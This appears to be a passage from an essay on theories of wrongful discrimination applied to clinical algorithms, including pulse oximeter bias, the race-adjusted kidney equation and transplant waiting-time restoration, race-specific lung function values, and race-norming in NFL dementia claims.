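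Her main example is Amy, whose partner abused her. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices life insurance accurately will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse her, but by using the abuse as a reason to charge her more, it adds a financial loss to her injuries.

The decision-maker need not cite the injustice as a reason. Hellman also describes Aliyah, who attended a school that the state had unjustly underfunded. An employer turns her down because she lacks skills. A medical parallel would be a man whose landlord illegally left his flat damp for ten years. His damaged lungs raise his surgical risk score, and he loses his place on the list for a new hip. The surgeons had nothing to do with the flat, but because of their decision, the landlord's wrongdoing harms him further.

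The principle applies to accurate tools as well as inaccurate ones. If managers underrate women's work, their ratings are false, and better data would help. But the man's lungs really are weak, so greater accuracy won't help him. Changing the variables may not help either. In another of Hellman's examples, a lender replaces income with credit history, health and marital status because discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay, but discrimination has probably affected all of those too.

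Hellman presents avoiding compounding injustice as a reason that others can outweigh. The surgeons should not perform an operation that would probably kill the man, but they could offer him three months of breathing exercises and then score him again. She thinks good evidence that injustice caused the disadvantage is enough for the reason to apply, and that the reason weakens as the evidence does. She leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding misfortune that was nobody's fault.

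Taken alone, Hellman's principle favours treating direct and indirect discrimination alike, whereas American law restricts direct discrimination more severely. She thinks this legal difference makes some sense because singling people out by race or sex usually demeans them, and often compounds injustice too, while indirect discrimination is much less likely to be demeaning. Moreau denies that there is any deep moral difference between the two.

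### Patterned inequality

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks Hellman's examples are persuasive for other reasons. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and it is bad to make such people worse off whether a crime or an illness put them there. An insurer that profits from abuse also seems to accept the abuse.

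That second concern disappears when the decision-maker would use the same test in a world without the injustice. Eidelson imagines a prisoner who is denied early release because a personality test shows that he is prone to violence. He would have passed if nobody had abused him as a child. But the state only wants to know whether he is dangerous, and would want to know this even if child abuse did not exist. Eidelson thinks the state owes him what it owes any prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his circumstances and equally dangerous. The surgeons could make the same argument about the man from the damp flat, since they would test lungs even in a city where every flat was dry.

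Eidelson proposes that we should worry instead about patterned inequality, in which disadvantage follows lines such as race and sex. Patterns of this kind do damage that an equally large but scattered inequality would not:

- They create self-confirming stereotypes. If employers expect less of Black applicants and hire fewer of them, some will see little point in training, and the employers' expectation will seem justified.
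- They concentrate disadvantage. Where neighbourhoods and friendships divide by race, one person's lost job also means fewer useful contacts for the neighbours.
- They weaken sympathy. Eidelson contrasts the public response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

Eidelson says the case for reducing the pattern would be as strong if it had arisen innocently. The concern also applies to accurate tools, because in an unequal society the people most likely to do well will mostly be people who already have advantages. Prediction strengthens this effect, because disadvantaged people who would do well tend to look less promising beforehand, as they have less in common with the people who usually succeed. A hospital that offers a rehabilitation course to the patients most likely to finish it may miss many poorer patients who would have finished.

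Because the argument depends on results, it can also count against a remedy. In one of Eidelson's cases, a bank relaxes its rules so that more Black applicants get mortgages, and many of them then lose their homes. Judged by his concern, the original rules would be better, although they produced a bigger disparity. By the same reasoning, giving a risky treatment to more people in a disadvantaged group is no improvement if most of them end up sicker.

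In her reply, Hellman agreed that patterned inequality is harmful and that we have good reason not to entrench it, but denied that this explains all of our unease. Eidelson reports in a note that Hellman still holds that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself, and that she suggests she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

Eidelson's argument about treatment seems stronger than Hellman's. Two patients with equally weak lungs should surely have the same chance of surgery, even if a landlord caused one case and a childhood infection caused the other. But patterned inequality is a poor answer to a patient who asks what the hospital did to her, because it concerns society as a whole. Hellman's principle at least gives her a complaint of her own. It also usefully prompts developers to ask how patients came to have the trait each input records.

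### The pulse oximeter

We can compare these accounts by applying them to the pulse oximeter, a device that most hospital patients have worn. It clips onto a fingertip, shines red and infrared light through it, and measures how much of each passes through. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from blood that does not, and the device uses a formula to turn the ratio into a percentage.

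Manufacturers derive a pulse oximeter's formula from healthy volunteers who breathe low-oxygen air while researchers take blood samples. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a formula that works for pale fingers may give readings that are too high for dark ones. Researchers had published evidence of errors in Black patients by 1990.

The problem became widely known in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each reading. The data came from patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020 and from patients in intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

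"Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement" reports how often an oximeter gave a reassuring reading of 92 to 96 per cent while the patient's blood oxygen saturation was below 88 per cent, a dangerously low level. In the Michigan data this happened in 88 of 749 measurements for Black patients (11.7 per cent) and 99 of 2,778 for white patients (3.6 per cent). In the older data the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

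The study used patients' race and did not measure their skin colour. The error is also probably rarer among patients in general, because doctors tend to take arterial blood from patients they are worried about, but neither limitation explains the threefold gap.

The error was more serious during the covid pandemic because doctors were using oximeter readings to decide which patients needed treatment. In 2022 Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues found that the errors had made doctors slower to recognize that some Black and Hispanic patients were eligible for treatment.

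In February 2021 the FDA warned that skin colour and other factors can affect oximeter readings, and its outside advisers discussed the problem in 2022 and 2024. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test the devices on at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 per cent if that was more. Its draft guidance of January 2025 proposed at least 150 volunteers with a wide range of skin tones, but did not cover oximeters sold for general wellness. In Britain, an independent review led by Margaret Whitehead called in March 2024 for changes to how the health service tests, buys and uses the devices.

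A harm theorist can explain most of what is wrong here. Patients went without oxygen or drugs they needed, and the harm fell more heavily on one group. Hellman's principle is harder to apply because skin pigment, like height, is not the effect of an injustice. Eidelson notes that Hellman's account does not cover height rules that exclude women.

Hellman discusses facial recognition software that works badly on Black faces because developers trained it mainly on white ones. If injustice explains why they left Black people out, she counts the errors as injustice in the data. If injustice also explains the lack of Black people among the oximeter's volunteers, a doctor who relies on a false reading unknowingly compounds that injustice.

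The oximeter fits Moreau's description of a structural accommodation better. Its formula suits light skin, and for decades people treated the result simply as the patient's oxygen level. Once the error was known, doctors could check patients with dark skin by taking blood from an artery in the wrist, which hurts. The extra test makes dark skin look like the special case, even though the formula favours light skin.

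Physics explains why the error was possible, but a standard that accepted two dark-skinned volunteers out of ten helps explain why the error reached the wards. Engineers might object that the cause is physics and not anybody's social position, but that would leave out the effect of the standard.

Whether the device also contributes to subordination depends on the social position of the people it misreads. Dark nail varnish can disturb oximeter readings too, but people who wear it are not a subordinated group, and they can take it off. Black patients often have more trouble getting staff to believe them. When a Black patient says he is breathless and the screen shows 95 per cent, a doctor who already suspects him of exaggerating now has a number to support the suspicion. The error therefore delays his oxygen and weakens his authority to describe his own body. The claim about his authority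 is an inference, since Sjoding and colleagues did not study what doctors believed.

### Whether the three wrongs are really one

Some philosophers think Moreau draws more distinctions than she needs. In *Discrimination, Subordination, and Pluralism*, Kolodny (2020) argues that a structural accommodation is simply a difference in consideration, because it takes some people's interests into account and not others'. On this view, the oximeter's makers gave more consideration to patients with light skin, and the term "structural accommodation" adds nothing to that description.

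Kolodny has a similar doubt about basic goods. By Moreau's definition, a good is basic only if a person needs it to be seen as an equal. But if lacking it makes others see her as less than an equal, she already has a complaint about subordination. Kolodny's example is people in remote places who lack clean water. For Indigenous communities, the shortage reinforces an old stereotype that they are dirty or primitive. Other remote residents have the same shortage but don't lose standing, at least for the first few years, so by Moreau's definition water is not yet a basic good for them.

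They still have a complaint, which Kolodny explains without mentioning status, because the government could improve their supply without being unfair to anyone else. A patient with dark skin could make the same complaint about the oximeter.

Sangiovanni accepts that wrongful discrimination fails to treat people as equals but, as Moreau reports, he thinks this always involves a socially subordinated group. He sees losses of deliberative freedom as symptoms of subordination, which he finds objectionable because of its social meaning.

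Moreau replies with the case of rural bus services in Britain. When a government cuts them, it takes a basic good from older people who can no longer drive. Some of those people are comfortably middle-class and do not belong to a subordinated group, yet they cannot take part in society as others do. Sangiovanni had answered that elderly and disabled people are a subordinated group, but Moreau thinks this treats people in very different positions as a single group.

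She concedes part of her critics' point by saying that all three wrongs treat some people as inferior to others, though in different ways. This seems a reasonable defence, although it makes the list less important. Most patients whom a clinical tool fails will not care which kind of inferiority they have suffered. The question about basic goods is still worth keeping, because reviewers can use it to identify the services where they should be strictest.

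In *Subordination and the Wrong of Discrimination*, Viehoff (2024) raises a deeper doubt about whether subordination explains why anything is wrong. He points out that a soldier is subordinate to an officer without being wronged, so something else must make subordination wrong when it is. If the reason is that people give a group's interests too little weight, that is wrong even when they have no power to subordinate anyone. If the reason is that one group has unjustified power over another, that power would be just as objectionable if each group had it over the other. Either way, he argues, we could explain the wrong without mentioning subordination.

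Viehoff keeps the idea of subordination, which he describes as a set of disadvantages that reinforce one another. He borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a cage made of thin wires, each easy to avoid on its own. For example, growing up in a poor neighbourhood limits a child's schooling, which later limits the chance of moving out. Such patterns do a great deal of harm and survive attempts to change one part at a time. They can therefore make discrimination an urgent practical problem even if subordination is not what makes it wrong.

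Moreau answers that she never meant to reduce discrimination to something more basic. She assumes, as many laws do, that we have a duty to treat people as equals, and asks what violates that duty. She adds that features that are harmless or only mildly bad on their own can be seriously objectionable together, so examining each one separately may miss what is wrong.

A hospital could act sensibly on either view. If Viehoff is right, using the oximeter wrongs patients by exposing them to avoidable danger, and subordination explains why a new formula may not be enough while staff still discount what Black patients tell them. If Moreau is right, the device's contribution to that subordination is a further wrong. A reviewer who is unsure can rely on Viehoff's view, which requires accepting less and supports most of the same remedies.

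### Relational equality in machine learning

Researchers who study fairness in trained models have mostly worked with distributive ideas, and Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, wants them to add relational ones. Kong concentrates on the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, which bases fairness on equality of opportunity. The book distinguishes three versions of that ideal, and Kong connects each with a statistical test:

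| Version | What it requires | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar chances for people who are similarly qualified now | Calibration |
| Middle | Discounting differences in qualification that discrimination has caused | Equal error rates |
| Broad | A society in which people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well | Equal allocation |

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prefer the middle version because, unlike the narrow version, it accounts for past injustice. Developers can also act on it when they design a model, whereas the broad version mainly concerns institutions such as schools.

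Kong agrees that unfair models are wrong because they sustain structural inequality, meaning lasting arrangements that favour some groups over others. An insurance model that wrongly treats red cars as risky costs their owners money, but Kong considers this mainly an economic problem because those owners are not a disadvantaged group.

The disagreement is about whether the distribution of opportunity or other goods explains everything wrong with structural inequality. Kong thinks distribution can account for allocative harms, such as lost income, but not for representational harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out. Kong also thinks it does not explain why a system should not reinforce the ranking of some groups above others. Kong therefore proposes a framework that combines distributive and relational equality and applies to every stage of building a model.

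A symptom checker could give equally accurate advice for every skin colour when patients upload photographs of their rashes, even though all the app's own pictures show pale skin. A test of error rates would not reveal a problem. But the app would still present light skin as normal, and Kong's framework gives a reviewer a reason to object to that.

A distributive theorist can reply that equal standing is itself a good, and that the app gives patients with dark skin less of it. The reply is fair, but researchers would then have to measure standing, which the usual statistical tests leave out.

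Kong's other lesson is that the source of an inequality may lie outside the model. Kong recounts the textbook's discussion of a study that found women driving for Uber earned less than men. The study attributed the gap to experience, speed and location, not to discrimination by the algorithm or customers. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that women may leave the platform after customers harass them, face more disapproval for driving fast, and avoid places where they feel unsafe. Similarly, a hospital that traced Black patients' longer waits for a scan to late referrals would still have to find out why their doctors had referred them late.

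## Race in clinical formulas: judging a tool that may be accurate and still demeaning

Pulse oximeters misread Black patients because their makers gave too little thought to skin colour. Some clinical formulas, by contrast, use race openly, raising or lowering a patient's result according to the race that staff enter. Defenders of this practice, known as race correction, say that the results would be less accurate without it, often for the patients it singles out. If they are right, a formula that is wrong on a relational account may be acceptable on a distributive one.

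KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that more and more specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that adjust for race. The kidney and lung tests are two of the best-known examples. Another comes from a legal settlement that let doctors score the dementia tests of retired American football players differently according to race.

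### How the kidney equation worked

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. A high level in the blood usually means the kidneys are failing to clear creatinine, but muscular people also produce more of it.

The first widely used equation appeared in 1999 and raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21 per cent. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount that its developers justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average than white people, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, published a replacement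 with a smaller increase. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, its equation is:

Estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

For a fifty-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68, the equation gives about 18 if the laboratory records him as white and 20.9 if it records him as Black. In the United States, a patient can start to collect waiting time for a donated kidney when dialysis begins or when the estimate falls to 20. The man already qualifies if he is recorded as white, but if he is recorded as Black, his estimate must fall to about 17.3 before it is multiplied by 1.159 to reach 20. If his estimate falls by three points a year, he will qualify about eleven months later than if he were recorded as white.

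The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, says waiting time is a major factor in a candidate's priority. Its notice *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* acknowledges that including race in eGFR calculations led doctors to underestimate how sick some Black patients were. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reported that the calculation had delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

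### What removing race did to the errors

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which in 2021 recommended that every American laboratory switch to an equation without race. CKD-EPI produced the new equation by refitting the old one to the same patients' data without the race variable. It gives the fifty-year-old man an estimate of 19.2, whatever his race.

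The developers tested several equations on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in each group, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The last equation also uses cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
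| 2009, with the increase for Black patients dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Critics of the 2009 equation were right that it made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. But the 2021 creatinine equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function by about as much, and its error for everyone else is larger than before. The difference between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 points to 7.6. On another measure, the share of estimates within 30 per cent of the true value, the change nearly closed the gap. The share rose from 85.1 to 87.2 per cent for Black patients and fell from 89.5 to 86.5 for others. Someone could therefore argue that removing race made the equation fairer or less fair, depending on the measure they chose.

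Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the test is a poor guide to errors around the transplant cut-off of 20. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that race-specific creatinine equations tended to overestimate Black people's kidney function, but the size and even the direction of the errors varied considerably between equations and studies.

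The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Someone whose kidney function is underestimated may see a specialist sooner, but may also be denied a drug because it is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. The developers projected that the 2021 creatinine equation would raise the number of Black American adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 to 5.18 million. Among other adults, the number would fall from 25.17 to 22.02 million, and some of the people no longer counted would in fact have the disease.

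Hospitals that dropped the increase without adopting a new equation chose the option with the largest error for Black patients. The combined test is the better alternative because it is almost exactly right for the typical Black patient. Many hospitals have yet to make even the simpler change. McGovern (2026) introduces a panel of clinicians on the 2021 equation in *From Equation to Equity* by noting that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

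### Giving back waiting time

The transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. Another policy, which took effect in January 2023, gave every transplant programme a year to identify the Black candidates on its list whom the old equations had delayed and apply to restore their lost waiting time. A candidate qualified if an old blood test gave an estimate above 20 with the increase for race and 20 or below without it.

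HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* summarises a national study of the policy by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. They compared transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes in those years could explain part of the increase. Khazanchi told Boston Medical Center that Black patients still do not receive transplants equitably, given how much more often they develop kidney failure.

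Many candidates received no extra waiting time. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients received some, including one who gained 21 years. Of the others, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list, nine had died, and 104 had no blood test on file that could prove the delay. Nationally, according to CU Anschutz, Jesse Schold found that 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year.

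The missing records are a clear case of what Hellman calls compounding injustice. Patients whom doctors rarely tested are the least likely to have an old result, and under the policy the lack of one is a reason to refuse them. It is less clear that the poorest patients lost out most, because those who gained waiting time at Northwestern did not live in significantly richer areas than those who did not. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that staff help patients find results held by other clinics. The transplant network tightened its requirements in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), effective that September.

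The corrections don't increase the supply of kidneys, so some other candidates must wait longer. Those candidates had no claim to keep an advantage they gained only because the old equation held other people back, even if they had done nothing wrong. The corrections also rely on recorded race, since only Black candidates are eligible, so anyone who objects to every medical use of race would have to object to this one too.

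### Judging the kidney equation

The harm at the transplant cut-off is serious because an extra year of waiting is often a year on dialysis, and Obayemi and colleagues report that only about 41 per cent of patients on haemodialysis survive for five years. At other cut-offs, the old equation helped Black patients. Doctors avoid metformin, a common diabetes drug, in people with very weak kidneys, and more Black patients became eligible for it when doctors began using race-adjusted estimates in place of raw creatinine levels. Some researchers also feared that removing race would lead doctors to turn down more Black people who offered to donate a kidney, or to give Black cancer patients smaller doses of chemotherapy.

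The evidence on diabetes drugs is reassuring so far. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) applied the old and new equations to 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found little difference in which drugs and doses the patients could have. A harm theorist weighing all this would probably still favour removing the coefficient, because a delayed transplant harms a patient more than most of the errors that removal causes. The case for removal would be weaker in a clinic that used the equation only to prescribe drugs.

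Whether the old equation demeaned Black patients is harder to decide. Laboratories and hospitals had power over them, which easily meets Hellman's condition about power, so the dispute is over what the adjustment expressed. The equation's developers were not careless about Black patients. Of the 8,254 people in their data, 2,601 were Black, and these participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than others with the same GFR. The developers raised the estimates for Black patients to make them accurate, which a well-informed observer could take as a sign of concern.

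But the equation sorted everyone into Black and not Black. It raised the result of a thin Black woman but not that of a white bodybuilder, although the adjustment was originally justified by muscle mass. A man with one Black grandparent could change his result by 16 per cent through his answer to a single question about race. People who knew this could reasonably conclude that medicine was treating Black bodies as a biological exception. The more charitable explanation, that the adjustment was needed for accuracy, became harder to believe after 2012, when the same research group published an equation that used cystatin C, ignored race and was about as accurate. Few laboratories measured cystatin C routinely, but a profession embarrassed by the racial adjustment could have pressed them to start.

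The transplant system is more to blame than the equation's developers for giving too little weight to patients' interests. An error of three or four points seldom matters to someone with healthy kidneys, but near a fixed cut-off it can decide whether a patient joins the transplant list. Anyone could have seen that some Black patients would miss out by multiplying 18 by 1.159. The transplant network set the cut-off and held the records, but it acted only after a public campaign against race-based formulas.

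The equation also fits Moreau's account of social subordination. Black Americans already had more kidney failure and later referrals, and the adjustment made their kidneys look healthier on laboratory reports than they were. A patient who felt ill had to convince a doctor whom the report had reassured. A transplant is close to a basic good in Moreau's sense, since a person who spends several days a week on dialysis will struggle to work or travel as others do. For all these reasons, the hospitals were right to give up the old equation, even if a reviewer is undecided about whether it was demeaning.

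### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out and how fast. Taller people have bigger lungs, and lungs weaken with age, so clinics compare each result with the average for healthy people of the same age, height and sex. For many years they also matched patients by race.

Suppose a Black woman blows out 2.6 litres, and her clinic orders more tests for anyone below 80 per cent of the expected volume. If the clinic expects 3.0 litres, the average for healthy Black women of her age and height, she is at 87 per cent and goes home. If it expects 3.3 litres, the average across all races, the same breath puts her at 79 per cent and she has more tests.

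In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended that clinics stop choosing reference values by race and use a single set, GLI Global, for all patients. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared results under the old and new values in Black and white patients. The change gave more than 10 per cent of Black patients a new finding of restriction, meaning that their lungs appeared to hold too little air, and more than 20 per cent a more severe result. The total number of Black patients classified as having restriction rose by nearly 40 per cent.

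American authorities use lung test results to set disability payments. In 2024 James Diao and colleagues estimated that the new values could raise annual payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower payments to white veterans by about $0.5 billion.

The case for the accuracy of race-specific lung function values is weaker than it was for the kidney equation. Neither the race-specific nor the race-neutral values can be checked against a true figure, since the dispute is over what counts as normal, but researchers can check whether a low result predicts illness. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025), low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and adjusting for race does not improve predictions of later illness or of complications after surgery. *Adopting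 Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* cites growing evidence that the race-neutral values predict breathlessness, walking distance and death at least as well as the race-specific ones.

Healthy Black people in the reference data may have had lower average lung function partly because many of them grew up beside busy roads, breathing dirty air. If so, a doctor who compares a patient with that average treats the effects of pollution as a natural feature of Black lungs. In Hellman's terms, an earlier injustice then becomes a reason to deny the patient treatment or compensation.

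Race correction of lung tests also has a worse history than the kidney equation. *Reassessing the Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a teaching session for medical students, reports that Thomas Jefferson cited a supposed defect in Black people's lungs as a reason they were suited to field work. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that bodily differences between the races justified slavery. A rule that sets lower expected values for Black patients' lungs repeats an old insult even if the technician has heard of neither man, and no gain in accuracy excuses it. There is therefore a strong case that these values demean Black patients.

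Nothing suggests that most clinics discounted Black patients' interests on purpose. They followed their profession's guidance, often using software that applied the adjustment automatically. The societies that issued the guidance were better placed to ask whether a separate expected value for each race would hide disease, and they could have found the link between low readings and death. The adjustment also helped keep Black workers in a lower position, because a miner or factory worker with damaged lungs could be judged normal for his race and lose a claim against the employer who had exposed him to the dust.

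Removing race from the formula can do harm here too. Some jobs, such as firefighting, require a minimum lung function, and a Black applicant who used to pass may now fail. A surgeon deciding whether a Black patient with lung cancer can manage without part of a lung will see a lower figure than before, and may withhold an operation that could save the patient's life. The main problem in these cases is the fixed cut-off. Doctors who set it using race-specific results need to check whether it still separates people who can do the job, or survive the operation, from those who cannot.

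The replacement is not free of race either. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that GLI Global is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations, and that "race neutral" only means that nobody uses the patient's race to choose between them. Some reference values for other measurements in the same set of tests, total lung size and how well the lungs pass gas into the blood, come from white populations. A clinic that applies those values to everyone has removed race from the form but kept a white standard, which is what Moreau means by a structural accommodation.

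### Dementia tests for retired football players

The National Football League agreed to a settlement of about $1 billion with former players who had brain injuries. To claim for dementia, a player took tests of memory and reasoning, and a doctor compared his scores with those of healthy people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal judge tosses suit over ‘race-norming’ in NFL dementia tests* (2021) explains that doctors could use different baselines for Black and white players. The Black baseline was lower, so a Black player needed a worse score than a white player to qualify.

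Suppose healthy white men average 50 on a test and healthy Black men average 45, and the settlement pays players who score at least 15 points below the average for their race. A white player who scores 33 receives an award, but a Black player with the same score receives nothing unless his score drops to 30 or lower.

Two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, challenged the practice in court. A judge dismissed their suit in March 2021, but after a public outcry the parties changed the rules. WHYY's *Judge approves fix to end ‘race-norming’ in NFL concussion deal* reports that Black retirees could then ask for new tests or new scores. By August 2022, according to MPR News' *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022), the claims administrator had rescored the tests of 646 Black men, and nearly half now qualified for help. Sixty-one had early to moderate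 dementia, with average awards above $600,000, and almost 250 had milder symptoms that entitled them to as much as $35,000 in tests and treatment. KGUN 9's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* reports that 51 men were due an award once the administrator also factored in how long they had played.

The practice began for a respectable reason. Dementia is a decline from a person's earlier abilities, but doctors rarely know how a patient would have scored at thirty, so they use the average for similar people as an estimate. If many Black patients went to poor schools, a single baseline could make healthy people appear to have dementia. In a memory clinic, a lower baseline can protect them from a false diagnosis, which might cause them to lose a job or a driving licence.

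In the settlement, the race-based baseline protected the league, which would have had to pay for false diagnoses, while players whose diagnoses were missed lost their awards and treatment. The baseline was also a crude guess about these men, most of whom had been to college. A reviewer who asked whom each kind of error harms would have objected well before reaching the philosophical questions.

The other accounts also condemn the rule, and the distributive and relational verdicts agree completely in this case. Telling a Black man that he has lost less because he probably had less to begin with is demeaning on almost any interpretation, and the league and the settlement's administrators had power over his claim. Those who designed and ran the scheme could count how many Black and white claims failed, and should have done so before players had to sue. The rule turned the effects of bad schooling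 into a reason to pay less for a brain injury, and reinforced a stereotype of Black men as less intelligent.

### The argument from accuracy

The strongest defence of race correction is that it improves prediction. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that patients of every race do better, on average, when doctors use all the information that helps to predict illness, including race. Their argument does not depend on why race is predictive, and it might stand in for ancestry, poverty or exposure to pollution.

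Suppose a treatment gives a patient who has a disease 9 units of benefit and does 1 unit of harm to a patient who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk of having the disease is above 10 per cent. Of 1,000 patients, half belong to a group with a 14 per cent risk and half to a group with a 4 per cent risk.

| Policy | Higher-risk group (70 ill, 430 well) | Lower-risk group (20 ill, 480 well) | Total benefit |
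|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 630 − 430 = 200 | 180 − 480 = −300 | −100 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the higher-risk group only | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A doctor who does not know which group each patient belongs to sees an average risk of 9 per cent and treats nobody. Knowing the groups adds 200 units of benefit, all of which go to the higher-risk group. Manski and colleagues prove that extra information of this kind can never lower the total benefit. They also show that the average gain per patient is the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by the average benefit to those patients. In the example, half the patients gain 0.4 units each, which averages 0.2 units per patient.

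They also give an example in which Black patients do best on 4 units of a drug and white patients on 2, with health scores of 8 and 10 on those doses. Giving everyone 3.5 units would remove the gap, but it would lower both groups' scores to 7.75. This is the levelling-down objection again, and a good reason not to judge a formula by whether it treats the races alike.

The proof rests on assumptions that are doubtful in the three examples. It assumes that doctors know the true risks, that the records measure the illness itself, and that one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else. Patients waiting for a kidney compete with one another, so the proof does not cover the most damaging use of the old equation. Manski and colleagues also set aside the football settlement. They distinguish using race to predict an outcome from race-norming, which changes the outcome itself by scoring the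 same performance differently. By that definition, the old lung values look like race-norming too, since they gave different results for the same breath depending on the patient's race.

The formula for the gain also shows why it may be small. Patients whose treatment changes when the doctor learns their race are often close to the cut-off, where treating and not treating are about equally good. Harvard Kennedy School interviewed researchers who had tried to build an accurate model of diabetes risk without race, using social conditions, family history and biological markers instead, and had found it very hard. The researchers then asked whether the extra accuracy from race makes much difference to decisions about breast cancer, lung cancer and heart disease, which is also the right question for a reviewer to ask.

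### When removing race costs Black patients care

A risk factor can predict disease much better in one racial group than in another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the American South, to see who developed bowel cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease normally raises a person's risk. Among white participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer compared with those who didn't, after allowing for age. Among Black participants, a family history made no detectable difference.

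The likely explanation is poor information about family history. Black participants were more likely to say that they did not know their family history and less likely to report one, although they had slightly more cancer. A blank family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, who may have an affected relative without knowing it. A model that ignores race treats the blank as equally reassuring for everyone, and Zink and colleagues found that such a model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk.

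Adding race to the model corrected this. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. The usual measure of how well a model ranks people barely changed for Black participants, from 0.608 to 0.611, so a reviewer who looked only at that measure would have missed the effect. A hospital that removed race from this model for the sake of equality would invite fewer Black patients for screening.

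The adjustment does well on all four questions. It reduces harm to the group that already has more cancer. It offers Black patients more attention, and the hospital could honestly explain in a leaflet that it includes race because medical records have served them badly. The developers looked for a weakness in the data that affected Black patients most, which is what giving their interests equal weight requires. More screening would also help to narrow a gap between the groups. The remaining objection is that any use of race in medicine, even a helpful one, supports a false picture of what race is.

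### Race as a social category

Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones made the best-known case against race correction in 2020. They collected examples from many branches of medicine and warned that such adjustments may steer attention and resources towards white patients. They also argued that racial categories do not correspond neatly to particular genes. Doctors who build these categories into a formula treat a group's average as a fact about each member's body, even though the members share a history more than a biology.

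Part of the argument concerns consequences, and Manski and colleagues can accept it wherever a correction makes care worse. The other part is relational. The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* quotes one critic, Jones, as saying that using race in medicine gives people a precedent "to think that race is real". Charles Manski and John Mullahy replied that medicine needs race only until researchers can measure ancestry and people's surroundings directly. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but the developers of the kidney equation might have said the same in 1999, and its race adjustment lasted more than twenty years.

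Manski also challenges the critics to explain why doctors may use every other characteristic they observe but not race. Hellman's account suggests that racial distinctions can carry a meaning that most others lack. Age also predicts illness, for example, but people have not used it to justify slavery, as they have race. That meaning is a reason for caution even when race predicts well, but people at risk of bowel cancer may have a stronger reason to want race included.

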